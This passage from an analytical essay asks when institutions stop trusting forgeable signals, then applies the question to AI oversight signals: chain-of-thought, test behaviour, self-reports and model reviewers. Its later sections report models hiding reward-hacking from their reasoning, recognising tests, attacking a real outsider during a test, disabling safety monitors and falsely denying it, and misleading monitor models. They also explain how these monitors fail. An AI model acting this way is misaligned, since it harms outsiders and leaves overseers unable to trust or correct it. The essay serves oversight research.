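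It is less certain that institutions react quickly whenever they bear the loss themselves. Curl's maintainers fit this pattern, since false reports wasted their own time and they ended the bounty in 13 to 19 months. But the federal government replaced $322 million in stolen food benefits between October 2022 and December 2024 without requiring chips in benefit cards, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Food and Nutrition Service Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program/Electronic Benefits Transfer* (2026). The agency in charge blamed the lengthy rulemaking process.

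The states' incentives may explain part of this. States issue the cards and pay about half the cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)*, while the federal government was paying for the thefts. A state that bought chip cards would have spent its own money mostly to save federal money. Losses may therefore shorten a lag only when they fall on whoever has to pay for the replacement, though one program is not enough evidence to establish this.

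### Deadlines and replacements

The evidence that deadlines shorten lags is the most direct, because the changes coincided with the deadlines. Certificate issuers kept using SHA-1 for a decade despite NIST's advice and a working alternative, then stopped on the first day after Microsoft's cut-off. Banks in the UAE had about eight months to drop text codes they had used for years, and by late March 2026 they reported that most customers had moved to approval in the bank's app.

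The UAE case doesn't show whether the deadline or liability made banks switch, though. According to OneSpan (2025), a company that sells login technology, the central bank's notice made banks liable for fraud in certain online card payments approved with a text code, from the day it was issued. Banks therefore had a reason to switch before the deadline. المنشاوي (2026) reports in *«المركزي» يُلزم البنوك بتعويض المتعرضين لاحتيال نتيجة إرسال «أو.تي.بي» فقط* that in July 2026 the central bank was still telling banks to refund customers when fraud went through a text code alone. Some banks may still have been sending codes after the deadline, or the order may have been meant for older frauds.

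Deadlines can also come late. NIST's final date for SHA-1 is 25 years after the first serious attack. People may even put off the work when a deadline is distant, which is presumably why NIST advises companies to submit their new modules well before the deadline. NIST's 2016 warning about codes sent by text message set no deadline, and it had no effect in the next nine years.

A ready replacement seems close to necessary for dropping a signal completely, but it isn't enough. Singapore's banks required customers to replace one-time passwords with a digital token, which approves logins from their phone, only if they had already activated one. Employers on Freelancer.com likewise could see workers' reputation scores on the same screen as their letters.

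A replacement does little by itself to shorten the lag. SHA-2 was available before NIST began urging people to use it in 2006, yet certificate issuers took another decade to switch from SHA-1. Centrelink already has PINs but still accepts a voice instead.

### Feedback and public demonstrations

In theory, institutions that check outcomes should notice a forged signal sooner. Curl fits this theory, since its maintainers could usually tell from the code whether a report was false. But employers on Freelancer.com discounted letters before most could have learned from a bad hire, and the food-benefit program kept the stripe even though states reported stolen benefits to the federal agency for more than two years. Feedback could plausibly shorten lags, but these cases don't show that it did.

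Public demonstrations have the weakest record of shortening lags. Centrelink has kept its voiceprint system for at least 44 months since a journalist fooled it. The SHA-1 collision can't have caused certificate issuers to stop using SHA-1, because they had already stopped.

The proposal to put chips on benefit cards fits best. It came about a week after a ProPublica investigation, and two officials told Hager (2026), in *After Millions in Stolen SNAP Benefits, Trump Administration Moves to Fight Theft*, that people had shared the story around the department. However, the rule had been in preparation since 2023, and the agency had told its inspector general that it expected to publish it by 30 September 2026. It came out on 23 October. The publicity may have prevented months of further delay or made almost no difference.

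These cases therefore offer little support for the idea, based on Nguyen's account of trust, that institutions drop a signal suddenly after one shocking failure. They can't rule it out, because an institution that quietly dropped a signal this way would be missing from the tables.

### The cost of giving up a signal too soon

A shorter lag isn't always better. If a new check costs an institution $20 per applicant, and each forger it catches would have done $500 of damage, the check pays for itself only when more than 4 percent of applicants are forging. An institution that switches when 1 percent are forging spends $2,000 on every 100 applicants to prevent $500 of damage. Switching early makes more sense when one forgery could do enormous harm or when the replacement takes years to install, both of which were true of SHA-1.

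When an institution stops relying on a signal, honest people lose an easy way to prove something about themselves, as newcomers without reviews did on Freelancer.com when employers gave cover letters less weight. Dropping login codes sent by text can also make accounts less secure. NIST warned against text codes in 2016 but noted that a password with a text code protects an account much better than a password alone. A bank that removed the codes before customers had an alternative would have made theft easier.

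Replacements can also shut people out. المنشاوي (2026) reports in *بنوك توقف التطبيقات الذكية لمتعاملين لم يستكملوا إجراءات «الدخول الرقمي»* that in October 2026, banks in the UAE blocked some customers from their apps because they hadn't completed face and eye checks. O'Connor (2026) argues in *The customer authentication gap banks can't afford to ignore* that multi-step logins have made it harder for many disabled customers to reach their accounts. Old signals can also have forgotten uses. Hyman notes that some cash machines still need the magnetic stripe to begin a transaction, and that some banks use it to let customers into the lobby after hours.

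An institution that doesn't want to drop a signal may use a detector to pick out the forgeries. This is riskiest early on, when few people are forging. Suppose a detector flags 80 percent of AI-written essays and 2 percent of honest ones, and a university runs it on 1,000 essays.

| Essays written with AI | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged students who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
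| 20 | 16 | about 20 | 55% |
| 100 | 80 | 18 | 18% |
| 300 | 240 | 14 | 6% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row. But a university that started using it when only 20 students in 1,000 were using AI would accuse more innocent students than guilty ones. If it relied on supervised exams instead, it would avoid these accusations but have to pay for rooms and staff.

Suspicion can hurt honest people even without a detector. In the Tilburg experiment, a general warning about ChatGPT may have led recruiters to mark down the best letters written without it. If so, an early warning about forgery could do the most harm to honest people whose work is good enough to look suspicious.

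## Predicting which signals used to oversee AI will fail next

Developers can't observe in advance whether an AI model will behave well once customers are using it, so they rely on signals, much as employers do. They read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, watch how it behaves in tests, ask it what it did, and have another model review its work. Evidence from 2026 has exposed weaknesses in all four. People will probably keep trusting good behaviour in tests the longest after it stops being reliable, because release decisions depend on it and nobody has a full replacement.

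### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. Overseers read it to learn why a model is doing something and to catch planned misbehaviour before it happens. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) described this as a promising method that misses some misbehaviour. They also warned that the method might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their development decisions would affect it. The warning came partly from researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

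Google has since shown how a developer can damage this signal by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning credit for a task without doing it properly) was also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

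The table turns these percentages into numbers of shortcuts, assuming that Google's measures all count the same ones.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

An overseer who counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had more than halved, but the solutions contained more shortcuts than before, including about four times as many that went unmentioned. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The experiment was small and not part of any product, so the effect on a commercial model could be larger or smaller.

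Training can teach a model to hide shortcuts without the model intending to hide anything. During training, a model makes many attempts at each task, and the kinds that earn more reward become more common. If attempts that mention a shortcut are penalized, attempts that take the same shortcut without mentioning it score better. By the end of Google's run, the ratio of unmentioned to mentioned shortcuts was about 4.5 times what it was at the start. An increase of just 1 percent per round of training would have produced that change in about 150 rounds.

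OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two measures that can serve as rough indicators of how hard reasoning text is to forge. The first is how much a model can do without writing any reasoning, since a model that needs no written plan can act without leaving one to read. The second is how well the model can control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI found that better base models and some design changes increase what a model can do without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase its control. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

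*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. Training models specifically to write reasoning that is easier to monitor worked in several settings, including for models whose reasoning had become less useful. It isn't yet known how well the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion. Much probably depends on what the training rewards. Rewarding text that helps a reader predict what the model will do could strengthen the signal, but rewarding text that looks innocent would repeat the mistake in Google's run.

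### Behaviour in tests

Before a model is released, testers put it in situations where it could misbehave, and take good behaviour as a sign that it will behave well in real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed case, which is reassuring only if the models acted as they would have in a real lab.

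The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body behind that study, had a serious failure in its own testing in July 2026. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity test, tried to get malicious code into the software of a real person unconnected to the test. It caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI had given it internet access and no explicit instructions against such behaviour. In a statement quoted by Cyber Daily, UK AISI said it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as intended, needed those instructions.

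In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs. A later version, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 percent, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did.

Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of this large apparent improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. Anthropic's newer models also wrote far more often that they might be in a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 did so in only 2 percent of runs.

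An invented example shows how large the second effect could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 percent of the runs in which it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises one test in ten, testers will see it misbehave 18 percent of the time. If its successor recognises nine in ten and is otherwise identical, that figure will fall to 2 percent, even though both models would misbehave 20 percent of the time in real use.

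A good result can also come from a lack of ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code either, but when it held back, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, not harm to others, so a more capable version might not hold back.

Tests can exaggerate danger too. GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in 32 percent of runs, but in 89 percent it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had treated them as real. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously when a model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated, because Mythos 5 described its real target that way in July.

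### A model's account of its own actions

People often ask a model what it has done or whether an action would be right, and they take the answer as a sign of how the model has behaved or will behave.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by simulating the July incident. They gave each model a summary of the work so far, along with up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. With all 16 pieces included, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but when left to continue, it carried on the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it still carried on in 3 of 25 runs.

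Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would cause harm. The result depends partly on the question, since only three models showed a clear gap between answers and actions when the researchers asked just whether the target was real. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about Mythos 5's training needed to check this.

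A model's account of what it has already done can also be wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring while doing routine coding work. One agent had removed a monitor and then "falsely claimed to the user" that it hadn't, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

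Under the definition used here, the denial was a forged signal whether or not the agent was lying. It was easy to check because the code showed that the monitor was gone. There is usually no such record for checking a model's account of why it did something. This one case doesn't show how common false denials are, but OpenAI could find out by comparing a random sample of its agents' reports with the logs of their actions.

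### Approval by another model

Agents produce far more text than people can read. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that one advanced AI agent typically reviews another's actions and reasoning. If the reviewer raises no alarm, overseers take this as a sign that a careful person would have found nothing wrong either. UK AISI also reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

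*Monitorability Is Trainable* lists three ways reading a model's reasoning can fail. The text may leave out the relevant information, it may present the information in a form readers can't easily understand, or the reviewer may draw the wrong conclusion from clear text. Better reviewers would help least when the information is missing. When models attacked in the simulated July incident, their reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11 to 57 percent of those runs, depending on the model.

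The reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 faulty arguments that models gave when asked whether the target was real, all of which supported the conclusion that it was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They report that in an earlier incident Anthropic's monitoring model would probably not have raised an alarm, because the agent's faulty reasoning justified what it did. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) likewise reports that monitoring can fail when reasoning is the main clue. Because a reviewer's approval isn't independent of the reasoning, both signals can fail together.

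A reviewer can also miss things it never looks at. In July 2026, Anthropic used an AI-run search to find past cases in which its models had reached real computer systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Staff came across that set in August while preparing files for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. The second search found all four known incidents and no others as severe.

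Finding four out of four incidents is limited evidence that a reviewer is reliable, because one that catches only 70 percent of incidents would still catch all four about 24 percent of the time.

Research on these signals also depends on AI models as reviewers. Järviniemi and colleagues used Opus 5 to classify the behaviour of every model they tested, including Opus 5. In the Tilburg hiring study, ChatGPT gave higher marks to cover letters it had helped to write, so a model may not be a neutral judge of its own work.

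### Five questions for a forecast

The earlier cases suggest five questions to ask about a signal that hasn't failed yet:

1. How fast is its forging cost falling?
2. Does anyone reward the signal itself, as opposed to the quality it is meant to show?
3. Does the institution check outcomes?
4. Does the institution bear the loss when the signal is wrong?
5. Does a replacement exist?

A signal will probably fail if it is getting easier to forge and people or models are rewarded for producing it. How long an institution then keeps trusting it depends more on whether the institution checks outcomes, suffers losses when the signal is wrong, and has a replacement. A simple rule is to expect a lag of less than two years if at least two of these three are true, and a longer lag otherwise.

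The table applies this rule to twelve past cases, based on the situation when forging became cheap or, for card stripes and text codes, the situation when the count started. It leaves out Duke's essay ratings and Princeton's exams because only the maximum length of each lag is known, and the actual lag could be shorter or longer than two years.

| Signal | Checks outcomes | Bears loss | Has replacement | Forecast | Actual lag (months) | Result |
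|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover letters, Freelancer.com | yes | yes | yes | short | under 1 | hit |
| Complex prose, machine learning papers | no | no | yes | long | about 12 | miss |
| Bug reports, curl | yes | yes | yes | short | 13–19 | hit |
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI | no | yes | no | long | 18 | miss |
| Unsupervised exams, IFoA | no | no | yes | long | 28 | hit |
| Remote exams, ACCA | no | no | yes | long | 29 | hit |
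| Homework grades, Texas | no | no | yes | long | 36 or more | hit |
| Voiceprints, Centrelink | no | no | yes | long | 44 or more | hit |
| SHA-1, website certificates | no | no | yes | long | −5 | miss |
| Card stripes, US shops | yes | yes | yes | short | 44 | miss |
| Card stripes, US food benefits | yes | no | yes | short | 132 or more | miss |
| Text codes, Singapore and UAE banks | yes | mostly no | yes | short | 98–116 | miss |

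The rule is right in six of the eight AI cases and none of the four older ones, so overall it does no better than a coin toss. Even six out of eight is weak evidence, because coin tosses would get at least that many right about 14 percent of the time. Some of the hits are also doubtful. Employers on Freelancer.com reacted before most of them could have checked any outcomes. If Centrelink turned out to track voiceprint fraud closely, the rule's forecast for it would change to "short" and be wrong.

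The rule missed older cases partly because it doesn't account for deadlines, such as Microsoft's for SHA-1. It also treats any existing replacement as ready to use, even though millions of shops had to buy new card readers. Counting a replacement only if the institution was already using it would correct the forecasts for food-benefit cards and text codes, raising the score to eight out of twelve. But adjusting a rule after seeing the answers can raise its score without making it better at predicting new cases.

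All twelve signals in these cases failed, so they can't test the forecast that a signal will fail. A test also needs signals that survived, such as workers' reputation scores on Freelancer.com. Someone using the questions would have correctly predicted that these scores would hold up, because they were valuable but still hard to fake. The same person would have been wrong about curl's detailed bug reports, which became reliable again even though they were still easy to forge.

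### Forecasts for the four signals

| | Written reasoning | Behaviour in tests | Model's own account | Model reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting cheaper to forge? | yes | yes, as models recognise tests | already costs nothing | probably |
| Does training reward it? | sometimes, by accident | yes | often | if approval earns reward |
| Do overseers check outcomes? | on some tasks | rarely | easy for logged actions | rarely |
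| Replacement? | partial (actions) | partial (monitoring real use) | yes, for actions (logs) | not at this scale |

The four don't differ in who bears the loss. A developer suffers when its model causes damage, but outsiders can bear much of that damage, as they could have in the July incident.

A model's own account is the weakest of the four, since a false sentence is as easy to produce as a true one. It probably won't mislead careful developers for long about actions that appear in logs. Users who can't or don't read the logs may trust it for much longer.

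Written reasoning is likely to become less reliable, but the lag may be short because researchers warned about the problem in 2025, and Google and OpenAI now publish measurements of it. If written reasoning does become less reliable, model reviewers will probably get worse at catching problems, though stronger reviewers could make up for part of the loss by relying more on actions. Developers will probably keep using model reviewers anyway, because no team of people could read 9.2 million transcripts.

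Good behaviour in tests has the worst combination of risk factors. Alignment training rewards it directly, models are getting better at recognising tests, and developers have to decide whether to release a model before anybody can observe it in real use. One testable forecast is that in December 2028, a main reason leading developers give for releasing a model will still be its good behaviour in tests that it usually recognises. If by then they rely mainly on evidence that test recognition can't affect, the forecast will be wrong.

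### Practices that give warning

A developer can run regular forging tests, in which it tries to produce a reassuring signal without the quality the signal is meant to show. For written reasoning, it could run OpenAI's two measures on every new model and set in advance the level at which it will stop relying on the reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger control over its reasoning than any current model, but nobody knew this at its release because the test for it didn't exist yet. For behaviour in tests, the developer could track how often each model recognises that it is being tested and report that figure next to the rate of bad behaviour.

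Overseers can also check a random sample of a signal against the best available evidence of what actually happened. If experts examine 300 transcripts that a model reviewer has approved and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of approved transcripts contain a problem. This is useful for common problems but not for rare disasters. If one approved transcript in 10,000 contained a serious incident, a sample of 300 would have a 97 percent chance of including none, even though 9.2 million transcripts would contain about 920. For rare problems, overseers would do better to plant known examples and count how many the reviewer catches, although planted examples may be easier to spot than real ones.

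Ground truth is most useful when it comes from a source the model's text can't influence. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team discovered the July incident because of unusual data transfers leaving its systems. Such checks also cost little to run continuously, unlike expert reviews.

An expiry date requires those who want to keep trusting a signal to show that it still works. A developer might decide that its evidence for relying on a model's written reasoning expires after six months or when the next major model is released, whichever comes first, unless new forging tests support it. The date has to be close because new models can arrive within months. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so a year-long approval could cover several models that nobody had checked. Someone also needs the authority to refuse renewals, or staff will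 renew everything.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) invited readers to bet on its assumptions in prediction markets. Market prices can change when traders have new doubts between scheduled tests, and a sharp move could trigger an early review. But the accuracy of those prices depends on what traders know, and they can't see a developer's unpublished results.

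### Whether a dozen cases can validate a forecast

A handful of cases may be too few to show whether this kind of forecast works. It would take about 25 independent cases to reliably tell a rule that is right three times in four from a coin toss. The table has twelve, and they aren't all independent, since two are exams under the same British regulator and two involve the same magnetic stripe. Whoever fills in the answers also knows how each case ended. And job applicants may be too different from AI models for us to learn much about one from the other.

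All of this is true, so the five questions can't be used to predict the month in which a signal will fail. But the forecasts for the four signals depend more on measurements of the signals themselves, such as Google's count of silent shortcuts, than on the old cases, which mainly suggest what to measure.

Even a rough forecast can be worth acting on if acting is cheap. Suppose a forging test costs $50,000 and could prevent a $10 million loss by revealing that a signal had failed. The test pays for itself on average if its chance of preventing the loss is above 0.5 percent. Developers who record dated forecasts now would also give researchers new cases to score that were made without hindsight.

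The same argument doesn't justify dropping a signal based on a weak forecast that it will fail. At the end of Google's training run, nearly two-thirds of the model's shortcuts were still mentioned in its reasoning, and an overseer who had stopped reading it would have lost that information.
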